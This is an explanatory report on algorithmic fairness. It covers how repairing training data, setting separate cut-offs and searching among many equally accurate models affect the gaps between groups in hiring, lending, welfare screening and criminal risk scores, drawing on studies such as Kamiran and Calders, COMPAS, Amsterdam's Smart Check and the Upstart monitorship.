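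The test would show how many good workers in each group the recruiters and the model had missed, and how often a different name had changed a decision. Several employers would have to take part to show whether a model they shared kept rejecting the same good workers. The test would be expensive, because detecting a difference of about two points would take tens of thousands of recruiters' decisions.

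If the model did better on all these counts, people who object mainly to prejudice and avoidable error would have good reason to prefer it to the recruiters. Supporters of antisubordination would also want to know how many people from group B got jobs.

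## Whether repairing the training data removes the disparity

If a model learned a disparity from old records, an obvious remedy is to change the records before training. People who blame the disparity on avoidable error have reason to expect this to work, since correct labels and fuller records should lead to better decisions. People who blame it on inequality expect less, because accurate records of an unequal society will still favour the advantaged group. They may still want to alter the data, but the altered data would describe a fairer society than the real one.

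Changing the target helped a great deal with the health score that had predicted cost instead of illness. The repairs below change the training examples without changing the target.

### Changing labels and weights

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three ways to repair training data. The hypothetical employer's 200 records, in which 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B were hired, can illustrate all three.

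The first repair, massaging, changes labels. The analyst wants both groups to have the overall hiring rate of 45 percent, and the number of labels to change in each group is

gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.30 × (100 × 100) / 200 = 15

So the analyst relabels 15 rejected people in group B as "hired" and 15 hired people in group A as "rejected". To choose them, the analyst trains a preliminary model on the original records and ranks everyone by score. Relabelling starts with the highest-scoring rejected people in group B and the lowest-scoring hired people in group A, because changing borderline cases should reduce accuracy the least. In the employer's records, ten of the rejected people in group B hold the trade certificate, so they come first, followed by five who don't. In group A, the 15 people hired without a certificate are relabelled.

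Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some examples count for more in training. Each example gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

which is how common that combination would be if hiring were unrelated to group, divided by how common it is. For a hired person in group B, this is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, hired | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
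| Group A, rejected | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, hired | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group B, rejected | 70 | 0.79 | 55 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 45 percent.

If a training program can't use weights, the analyst can resample the data by duplicating some records and dropping others until the four groups in the table have 45, 55, 45 and 55 members. The analyst can pick the records at random or start with the borderline ones. Kamiran and Calders call the second method preferential sampling. They reason that prejudice is most likely to have decided the borderline cases.

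### What a model learns from balanced records

A model trained on balanced records can still accept two groups at different rates. Suppose the employer retrains its certificate model, which uses only whether an applicant holds the certificate. Trained on the original records, the model scored certificate holders 0.75 and everyone else 0.25. After reweighing, the scores are 0.72 and 0.28. After massaging, they are 0.88 and 0.17, which makes the certificate a stronger predictor than before. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts 55 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B in all three cases, so neither repair reduces the 30-point gap.

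Reweighing has a very different effect on a model whose features predict hiring only because they reveal group membership. The earlier model with 15 such features accepted 95 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B. Reweighing makes the label unrelated to group, so these features no longer predict it, and everyone gets a score of 0.45. The 90-point gap disappears, but the employer can no longer use the model to choose among applicants. That is the right result if the features had nothing to do with the job.

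Reweighing works roughly like Pope and Sydnor's repair, and a feature keeps its predictive power within each group. People in group B hold fewer certificates, and changing the labels or weights does not give them more.

### Changing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, went after the features themselves. They began with a test of whether a set of records could produce a disparate impact at all, based on how well someone could guess each person's group from the other features. In the employer's records, a guesser who assigns certificate holders to group A and everyone else to group B is wrong about 45 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, or 35 percent on average. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Feldman and colleagues proved that a model selecting a share β of group B cannot fail the four-fifths rule if even the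 best guesser's average error is above

0.5 − β/8

The certificate model selects 25 percent of group B, which puts the limit at about 47 percent. The guesser's 35 percent is well below that limit, so these records do not pass.

To repair a feature, the analyst changes its values so that both groups have the same distribution, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on a university entrance test, with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400, with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both sexes average 475 and have the same distribution, so the scores can't be used to predict a person's sex. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 rank equally high within their own sex, so both get a repaired score of 625.

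An analyst who worries about losing too much information can repair the data only partially. A halfway repair would give the woman about 688 and the man about 563.

This repair closes gaps that reweighing leaves open. A call centre that repaired commuting distance would treat the nearest tenth of group B like the nearest tenth of group A, even if those in group B had much longer journeys. Supporters of antisubordination may like that. But the repair requires knowing each new applicant's group, and a cut-off of 625 on the repaired test is equivalent to 750 for women and 500 for men on the original. The repair therefore amounts to setting separate cut-offs, and supporters of anticlassification object to both for the same reason.

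### Results on real records

Kamiran and Calders tested their repairs on US census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19 percentage points larger among men than women. In the predictions of a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, the gap was 16.5 points. Deleting the column for sex did not change the gap, probably because the records also list people as husbands or wives. On Dutch census records of occupations, the same deletion cut the gap from 35 points to 18, so its effect depends heavily on what else the records contain.

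With preferential sampling, the gap for the US decision tree fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. For a model that compares each person with the seven most similar people in the records, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 0.1. The results were much the same whether or not the finished model was given each person's sex. The repairs also greatly reduced the gaps in the Dutch records and in data on crime in American communities, with what Kamiran and Calders considered very little loss of accuracy.

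The decision tree's loss of accuracy is larger than it looks. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right 76.3 percent of the time. Before the repair, the tree improved on that by fewer than ten percentage points, and the repair removed nearly a fifth of that improvement.

Feldman and colleagues tested their repair on the same census data, on 1,000 German credit records and on the results of 118 firefighters who took the New Haven promotion exam. All three data sets failed the four-fifths rule at first, and the repair could make all three pass. To measure how much accuracy was lost, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy on people with the favourable outcome and its accuracy on people without it. Full repair lowered this average from about 74 to 72 percent on the census data. On the German data, where the protected group was borrowers under 25, it fell from about 72 to 50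 percent, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suspected that something in the German credit decisions caused the difference, since other repairs also did badly on that data.

Repairing the census data for race and sex together reduced its usefulness for prediction about as much as repairing for whichever of the two reduced it more on its own. That is encouraging, but the data set was large enough to include plenty of people in each combination of race and sex. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of reference sheets on ways to reduce bias, the version of the repair in the AIF360 software toolkit accepts only protected characteristics with two values. To use it, an employer with applicants from six ethnic groups would have to merge them into two.

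In all these experiments, researchers trained a model on a table of past cases. An employer who gives résumés to a general-purpose language model has no such table to repair, so the employer would have to change the model's instructions or ask the developer to change the model.

### More records or better ones

Supporters of the error view would usually prefer to collect better data than to adjust what they have. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offered a way to work out which data to collect. They split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

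gap in errors = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

V, the variance, is the error from training on one particular sample and not another. It is usually larger for a group with few records, and more records reduce it. B, the bias, is the error from using a model too simple to fit a group's pattern, and a more flexible model reduces it. Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice. N, the noise, is the error that remains when the recorded features are not enough to distinguish people, and only new features reduce it.

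In practice, the analyst trains the model on samples of increasing size and plots each group's error rate. The curve usually follows the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records and δ is the level at which the error stops falling. Suppose the results look like this:

| Training records | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14% | 30% | 16 points |
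| 4,000 | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| 16,000 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 10 points |
| Unlimited (estimated) | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

More records of the same kind could remove half the original gap. Removing the other eight points requires a better model or better features. To find out which features would help, the analyst looks for the types of people for whom the two groups' errors differ most.

Chen and colleagues applied this to the census income data. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40 percent. Much of the remaining difference was among managers and executives. The model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women in these jobs and 16 percent of the high-earning men, compared with 54 and 46 percent in other occupations. The researchers suggested recording more precisely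 what kind of manager each person was.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The error rate for cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 percent depending on ethnic group, so a hospital could look for missing information about cancer patients in particular. In a third test, on book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors, and the curves suggested that adding reviews of women's books might eliminate the difference.

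The method is a sensible first step before anyone adjusts a model, but the noise is hard to estimate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues also left prejudiced labels out of their study. If managers had consistently marked group B down, the curves would not show it. Equal error rates can also coexist with a large gap in selection rates, so achieving them would not satisfy people who object to inequality.

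### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Few institutions have tested a repair in the field and let outsiders examine the results. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further review. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model for eight months, obtaining the city's code and documents and having the city run tests on the confidential data. It describes this analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

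The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among those it investigated, and avoid bias. Smart Check used 15 features, none of which was an applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Investigators could then ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them or visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean rejection.

The training data came from past investigations, so it covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of these people were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. The city admitted that its staff applied the label subjectively.

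The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of Dutch citizens and 17.7 percent of others. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. The city learned this from a trial on about a year of recent applications, which staff reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. The caseworkers had different biases from the model. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

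The city then reweighted the training data much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed. Among people labelled worthy of investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and did the reverse among everyone else. The difference between the two groups nearly vanished. Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But full-time parents had done worse than other applicants from the start, and the reweighting increased their disadvantage.

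From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a real problem than before. The city shelved the project in late November. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining biases, including the one against women.

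The surplus of investigations is fairly easy to explain. If half the people in the training data were worthy of investigation but only 7 percent of real applicants were, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true chance of about 9 percent. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the people in the old investigations, so weights that balanced the old records might not have suited them. Reweighting also couldn't add people to the training data whom caseworkers had never investigated.

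Amsterdam tested a single model, trained on an unusually skewed sample, in a three-month pilot, so its result is weak evidence against reweighing in general. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results. But Amsterdam took more care than most institutions, and its repair looked successful until the city used the model on new applicants. Kamiran and Calders's experiments can't rule out the same problem, because they tested on a held-back part of the same data set, where people resemble the rest by design.

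Another Dutch municipality stopped sooner, while it was still developing an improved model. According to *reexamining benefit recipients*, its entry in the same register, the municipality could not rule out that features such as language skills revealed people's origin.

### What the corrected records should contain

Barocas and Selbst raised the more basic objection that nobody knows what the records would have looked like without the prejudice. The employer's 200 records could come from a firm that misjudged 50 people or from one that made no mistakes, and massaging makes the same 30 changes either way.

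| True situation | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each group suitable; every change corrects a mistake | 50 | 20 |
| Half of each group suitable; people chosen at random | 50 | About 62 |
| Half of each group suitable; every change adds a mistake | 50 | 80 |
| The firm made no mistakes | 0 | 30 |

All four rows end with equal hiring rates. Even when the firm was prejudiced, relabelling people at random would make the labels less accurate, because most of the people hired from group A were suitable and most of those rejected from group B were not. The ranking used to choose whom to relabel has to do better than chance, but the analyst trains it on the firm's hiring decisions.

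Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the original labels. They admitted that this is debatable when a biased process produced those labels, but they thought any alternative would require assumptions about who had been mislabelled. A fall in accuracy after a repair could therefore mean that the model has become worse or that it has stopped reproducing the bias in the labels.

Closing the whole gap may also be too much. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argue that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of a difference, and that earlier repairs ignored this. With group membership averaged out, certificate holders score 0.71 and others 0.27. On those scores, group B's shortage of certificates accounts for about 13 of the 30 points. If the certificate is a fair requirement, an analyst could remove only the other 17 points by changing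 eight labels in each group instead of 15. Someone still has to decide whether the certificate is fair, and people who object to inequality would ask why group B has fewer of them.

The objection is strongest against claims to have corrected particular people's labels. Measuring the overall size of the prejudice is easier. An employer could test its managers with matched applications, as Kline and colleagues did with large companies. If group B's success rate in that test were ten points lower, the employer would have a reason to remove about ten points of the gap between the groups from its records. It still wouldn't know which rejections had been unfair, and the test would miss prejudice that works through schools or job titles.

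### The legal case for altering data

Cofone (2019), a law professor, argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that the law should require companies and government agencies to alter their training data, because hiding the protected characteristic rarely works. The altered data would look the way we believe they would without structural inequality. Cofone accepts that this is in some way to "lie" to the algorithm.

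Repairing the training data has legal attractions. Cofone thinks altering the data in advance escapes the conflict between avoiding disparate treatment and avoiding disparate impact. The approach could also help where no statute on disparate impact applies. A regulator could enforce it without understanding how a complicated model works, and it would prevent harm instead of compensating for it later.

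The first of these arguments applies best to reweighing, because the finished model never receives an applicant's group. It is much less convincing for Feldman and colleagues' repair, which adjusts each new applicant's features according to group. Even reweighing counts a hired person from group B twice as much as one from group A, and a strict supporter of anticlassification would call that sorting by group.

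The employer's 200 records contain equal numbers from each group, but a model trained on them still has a 30-point gap. Cofone is therefore too optimistic in claiming that Amazon's résumé screener would not have produced its criticised results if the company had trained it on equal numbers of men and women. The labels or weights have to change as well, which Cofone's other proposals cover.

For models that keep learning while in use, Cofone suggests encrypting the protected characteristic. Applicants would encrypt their data, and the company and a regulator would run the calculations jointly so that neither saw everything. This would help measure a disparity when people are reluctant to reveal their group, but there would still be no standard for what the data ought to look like.

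People who want to reduce inequality need that standard less, since they can choose a level of equality as a goal without claiming that it corrects the past, though they need other people to agree to it. Barocas and Selbst concluded in 2016 that a solution would require rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean, as well as stamping out prejudice and bias.

### A test of the repairs

An employer could test whether a repair works by training one model on its original records, another on the repaired records and a third on records with better features. All three would score the same new applicants, and the employer would hire a random sample of them and measure their work, as in the proposed comparison of recruiters with models. It would also have to compare groups that the repair did not target, since a repair in Amsterdam meant to help another group left parents worse off.

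A trial needs roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about four points, like the one between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Smart Check's first version. It should also run long enough to include applicants who differ from those in the old records.

If better features helped the employer identify more of the good workers in group B and the gap closed, avoidable error would have been the main cause of the gap at that firm. If the repaired model closed the gap by selecting people who did the job worse, the original records probably reflected a real difference between the groups. Supporters of antisubordination could still want the repair, but they would be asking the employer to accept worse job performance, which better data would not prevent.

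## Whether a smaller gap costs accuracy, and which gap counts

An employer that repairs its training data may close the gap between groups but hire worse workers. Barocas and Selbst argued in a 2016 essay that when the features that predict good work also reveal group membership, an employer can remove the disparity only by making less accurate decisions. Later research, some of it by Barocas, suggests that the loss of accuracy is often smaller than this implies and occasionally zero. But the loss depends on which gap the employer wants to close, because a model can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another.

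### One model, several gaps

Suppose an employer considers 100 applicants from each group, and that 50 people in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well. Its model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers, hired | 35 | 21 |
| Good workers, rejected | 15 | 9 |
| Unsuitable, hired | 15 | 9 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 35 | 61 |

In both groups, 70 percent of the people hired are good workers, and the model misses 30 percent of the good workers. But the employer hires 15 of the 50 unsuitable applicants in group A, or 30 percent, and 9 of the 70 in group B, or 13 percent. The selection rates are 50 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, a ratio of 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule.

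Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why these measures conflict. Let p be a group's base rate and FNR its false negative rate, so that the model correctly selects a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who really have the predicted quality. For every good worker hired, the employer also hires (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people, which here is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Dividing the unsuitable people hired by all the unsuitable applicants gives the false positive rate:

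FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so the false positive rates must also differ. In practice, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never selects an unsuitable person.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This arithmetic explains a dispute about COMPAS, the criminal risk tool. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and low-risk about half as often among those who did. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

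Both sides' figures were correct. Among the 6,150 people in the records Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, if PPVs and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants. The imbalance remained when "high-risk" was defined by the higher threshold that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

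A false positive in hiring benefits an unsuitable applicant, while in court it can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. If defendants rated high-risk get ten months and everyone else gets two, and the false positive rate is 30 percent in one group and 13 percent in another, people who would not have reoffended serve about 1.4 months longer on average in the first group. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people, in which case a high rating may be an advantage. The base rates may also be wrong, since they depend on which offences the police discover.

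### Which gap to close

The formula does not determine which measure to give up. A good worker has most reason to care about the false negative rate, while an employer has most reason to care about how many of its recruits are good workers. Supporters of antisubordination usually care most about the selection-rate gap, because it shows who gets the jobs.

Lenders disagree about which gap counts. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. Many lenders compare approval rates between groups. One instead compares the model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and considers the risk of discrimination low if the model doesn't widen the difference between groups. The hypothetical employer would pass a test like that,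 because it hires 50 and 30 percent of the two groups, which are their true base rates.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that regulators have focused too narrowly on approval and interest rates and neglected differences in how accurately models predict for each group. Blattner and Nelson had found such a difference in accuracy with thin credit files. A more accurate model could approve more of the reliable borrowers in a disadvantaged group even if the overall approval gap stayed the same.

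*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large American online lender, used another measure, the profit on each group's loans. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that a lender prejudiced against a group would demand more of applicants from that group, so its loans to them would be unusually profitable. The audit found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. The lender could correct its risk estimates by adding race and gender to the model, but the audit concludes that this would violate fair lending laws. It would presumably also raise the price of credit for Black borrowers, which people who object to inequality would probably oppose.

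### What equal selection costs

Most of the research on whether a smaller gap reduces accuracy concerns the selection-rate gap. With the same 200 applicants, a perfect predictor would hire all 50 good workers in group A and all 30 in group B, leaving a gap of 20 points. To close it, the employer would have to reject good workers from group A, hire unsuitable people from group B, or both. Each such decision is an error that narrows the gap by one point, so equal selection requires at least 20 errors and accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent. The employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule with only ten errors by hiring 50 people from group A and 40 from group B.

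The employer's actual model is far from that limit. It makes 48 errors, so its accuracy is 76 percent. In principle, the employer could hire 40 people from each group and make only 30 errors. It would turn away ten of the unsuitable people it hired from group A, and hire the nine good workers it missed in group B plus one unsuitable applicant. But the employer doesn't know who those people are.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, proved a general version of this limit. They measured a model's usefulness to a firm as

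U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of suitable people the model selects, and λ is how much the firm minds false positives. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two groups, with group 1 having the higher base rate, and let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people. Then some other decision rule with no selection-rate gap is at least as useful as the firm's model if, and only if, the model's U is no higher than

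1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

For the 200 applicants, setting λ to 1.5 makes U rank models in the same order as accuracy. The limit is then 0.75, which corresponds to 90 percent accuracy, and the employer's model scores 0.4. A firm therefore cannot defend a large gap by pointing to different base rates alone, unless its model is already extremely accurate. But the proof assumes that everyone's true outcome is known, and Laufer and colleagues caution that a usable model with no gap may be hard to find or may not exist.

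### Constraints and separate cut-offs

An analyst can target a particular gap directly, either by constraining the model during training or by setting a separate cut-off for each group afterwards. Lipton and colleagues favoured separate cut-offs for closing a selection-rate gap, but they tested only one constrained method.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran a much larger comparison of methods for reducing gaps in error rates. They trained 11,000 models on six data sets, the largest with 2.3 million records, using 20 combinations of learning techniques and fairness methods. They thought earlier studies had put separate cut-offs at an unfair disadvantage in two ways. Researchers had usually required cut-offs to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing competing methods to leave a small gap. Researchers had also applied the methods to different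 underlying models, so a method could win because its model predicted better rather than because it reduced the gap more effectively.

To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt compared methods with the same remaining gap. They also reset each constrained model's cut-offs to maximize accuracy, which undid the fairness constraint and showed how good the underlying scores were. On every data set, adjusting the single most accurate model's cut-offs by group matched or beat every other method at every size of gap. One popular constrained method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

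Closing the gap still lowered accuracy, but no other method offered a better trade-off between the two. Requiring exact equality can be especially harmful to accuracy, because the analyst may have to decide some cases at random in a group whose outcomes the model predicts well, just to match its error rates to another group's. Allowing a difference of a few points can avoid that. Training with a fairness method also helped on three of the five main data sets, where it produced the most accurate scores, apparently by improving the predictions themselves.

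Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, so their results may not carry over to a language model reading résumés. A bigger obstacle is that applying separate cut-offs requires using each applicant's group membership. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study would not use that information even to train a model, for fear of committing disparate treatment.

### Equally accurate models

A firm that will not use group membership in this way can still train many ordinary models and compare their results. Model multiplicity is the existence of many equally accurate models that decide individual cases differently. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training sample and which random numbers the program starts from. Suppose the employer retrains its model and gets a second one:

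| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers hired from group A | 35 | 33 |
| Unsuitable people hired from group A | 15 | 12 |
| Good workers hired from group B | 21 | 24 |
| Unsuitable people hired from group B | 9 | 13 |
| Errors among all 200 applicants | 48 | 48 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 30% | 45% and 37% |

The second model is a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning it serves the same business need about as well with a smaller selection-rate gap. That gap falls from 20 points to 8, and the ratio of selection rates, 0.82, passes the four-fifths rule. But a gap opens in the share of hires who are good workers, which is now 73 percent for group A and 65 percent for group B, so someone who agreed with Northpointe about COMPAS might prefer the first model.

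Multiplicity helps only when models make different predictions for some people. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes this from cases where two models work differently but make the same predictions. If the employer swaps one model for another that selects the same applicants, the gap will not change.

### Judging a model on new people

Finding a model that looks better on old records proves very little. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that selects every past applicant with a favourable label and everyone who applied after the firm began using its model. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no selection-rate gap on the new ones, but no business could use it. No clear line separates this rule from a very flexible model that has partly memorised its training data.

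Testing on held-back records usually guards against this, but in a lawsuit there may be none left, because the plaintiff can look through all the available data before proposing an alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants, and think a court would have to judge whether that expectation is reasonable. If an alternative beats a firm's simple formula on old data, a court should be more suspicious when the alternative is a complicated neural network than when it is another formula of the same kind.

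Judging in hindsight can be unfair to the firm too. Suppose two models look identical during development and the firm picks one arbitrarily. A year later, data on new applicants show that the other model would have had a gap three points smaller. The firm could not have known this when it chose, so the result is poor evidence that it did anything wrong, though it is a good reason to switch models now.

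### How hard the search is

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to do it quickly for every large problem. The task is like picking numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact total, because each type of applicant the firm accepts changes the two groups' selection rates by different amounts, and the firm wants those changes to balance exactly.

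Finding a nearly optimal model is much easier. If a firm knew everything about its applicant population, an efficient method could find a model whose gap was as close to the smallest possible as the firm wanted. So the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak excuse for a firm that has barely searched. But a real firm has only a sample of past applicants, and the proof does not show that it can learn a nearly optimal model from that sample.

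To test a simple search, the researchers trained 10,000 models for each technique. They repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen models' average results with those of a typical model from the same draw, for the census income records that Kamiran and Calders also used. The usefulness figures are values of U, which is 1 for a perfect model.

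| Technique and what varied | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | No clear change |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| Random forest, random starting numbers | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

Logistic regression computes a score from a weighted sum of features, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The gap fell reliably but modestly in all four searches. Only logistic regression became reliably less useful, and its loss was small. Kamiran and Calders's preferential sampling had narrowed the gap between men and women in these records much further, though with some loss of accuracy.

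On 1,000 German credit records, the same search did not reliably reduce the gap. There were fewer records, and the gap was very small to begin with.

With random forests, the model the search chose had the smallest gap on new records only 30 to 37 percent of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that would have been less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues think it may be a mistake to penalise firms for this, as some scholars have suggested doing.

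### When to stop

Firms complain that the search for a less discriminatory algorithm could go on forever. As one financial-services blog put it in 2022, "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues responded in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026) with a rule for when to stop searching.

Gains shrink as a search goes on, for a simple reason. If a firm trains 61 models in the same way, each is equally likely to have the smallest gap, so the last has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best. The expected gain from another model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, so the rule puts an upper limit on each. For the improvement, it assumes the most optimistic case, in which any better model would close the gap completely.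 For the chance, after t models, the limit is

1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk that the firm accepts of the limit being wrong at any point in the search.

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of ten points and δ is 5 percent. After 60 models, the limit on the chance that the next one has a smaller gap is about 11 percent, so the expected gain from training it is at most 1.1 points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain is at most 0.1 points. The firm stops when this limit on the expected gain falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value it puts on reducing the gap by one point. The 11 percent limit is much higher than 1 in 61 because it has to hold even if the firm has been unlucky so far, and no matter when the firm decides to stop.

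Hays and colleagues tried this on public records about income, employment and mortgages, training 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 people. The selection-rate gap often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always differed by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true gain from each additional model had fallen to hundredths of a percent, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The rule typically continued for tens of models longer than necessary.

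Hays and colleagues estimated that renting computers to train all of their roughly four million models would cost only around $165. Commercial lenders may train on millions of records with thousands of features, so each model would cost more. Larger samples should also make the models more alike, which leaves less to gain. The researchers therefore warn that their results may not represent commercial practice.

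Stopping after 60 models also means only that retraining in the same way would not shrink the gap much further. The employer might still find a much smaller gap by recording the results of a practical test or predicting a different target.

### Why gains can vanish

Sceptics also doubt that the reductions are real. When a firm tests many models and picks the one with the smallest measured gap, that result is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten points, but each is tested on a limited number of people, which gives its measured gap an independent random error of around two points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about five points. The firm will think it has halved the gap, but the gap will still be ten points on new applicants.

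This is why Laufer and colleagues checked their chosen models on a further set of records. The reductions on the census data persisted there, so luck cannot explain all of them. But the records used to choose the models and those used to check them came from the same collection, and next year's applicants may differ from this year's, as Amsterdam's welfare applicants apparently did.

A firm may not use a model that genuinely reduces the gap if it refuses to accept any loss of performance. Most of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study ran only a limited search, removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few trained thousands of models and chose the one with the smallest gap among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Others tolerated no loss. One specialist had met modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another objected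 that lenders let their models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before rebuilding them, yet would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That is a good argument against requiring the model with the smaller gap to perform exactly as well, although a lender could reply that it would rather avoid deterioration too.

Outsiders face a much harder search than the firm, because they usually lack its data and computers. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to show, with less data and computing, that a better model probably exists. The outsider trains as few as seven small models that strike different balances between performance and the selection-rate gap, then uses a formula to extend the resulting curve to models as large as the firm's. If the firm's model falls well short of the predicted curve, it can probably be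 improved. The outsider still needs a small part of the training data and an estimate of the model's size, and the researchers tested the method only on artificial data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead treats the existence of a less discriminatory alternative as a hypothesis to test statistically, since regulators have only limited data.

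### The evidence from a working lender

The best public evidence from a system in use concerns Upstart, an American platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans. After two advocacy groups raised concerns about its use of applicants' education data, Upstart and the groups agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. The firm also found an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity and was probably workable. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the firm recommended a method for future models instead of that alternative.

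The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up. Suppose the current model has an accuracy score of 0.80, with a plausible range from 0.79 to 0.81, and the alternative has a score of 0.795. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range. Upstart preferred to estimate the difference between the two models directly. Because both models evaluate the same people, this estimate can be precise, perhaps between 0.003 and 0.007, and Upstart would conclude that the alternative was worse. The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter.

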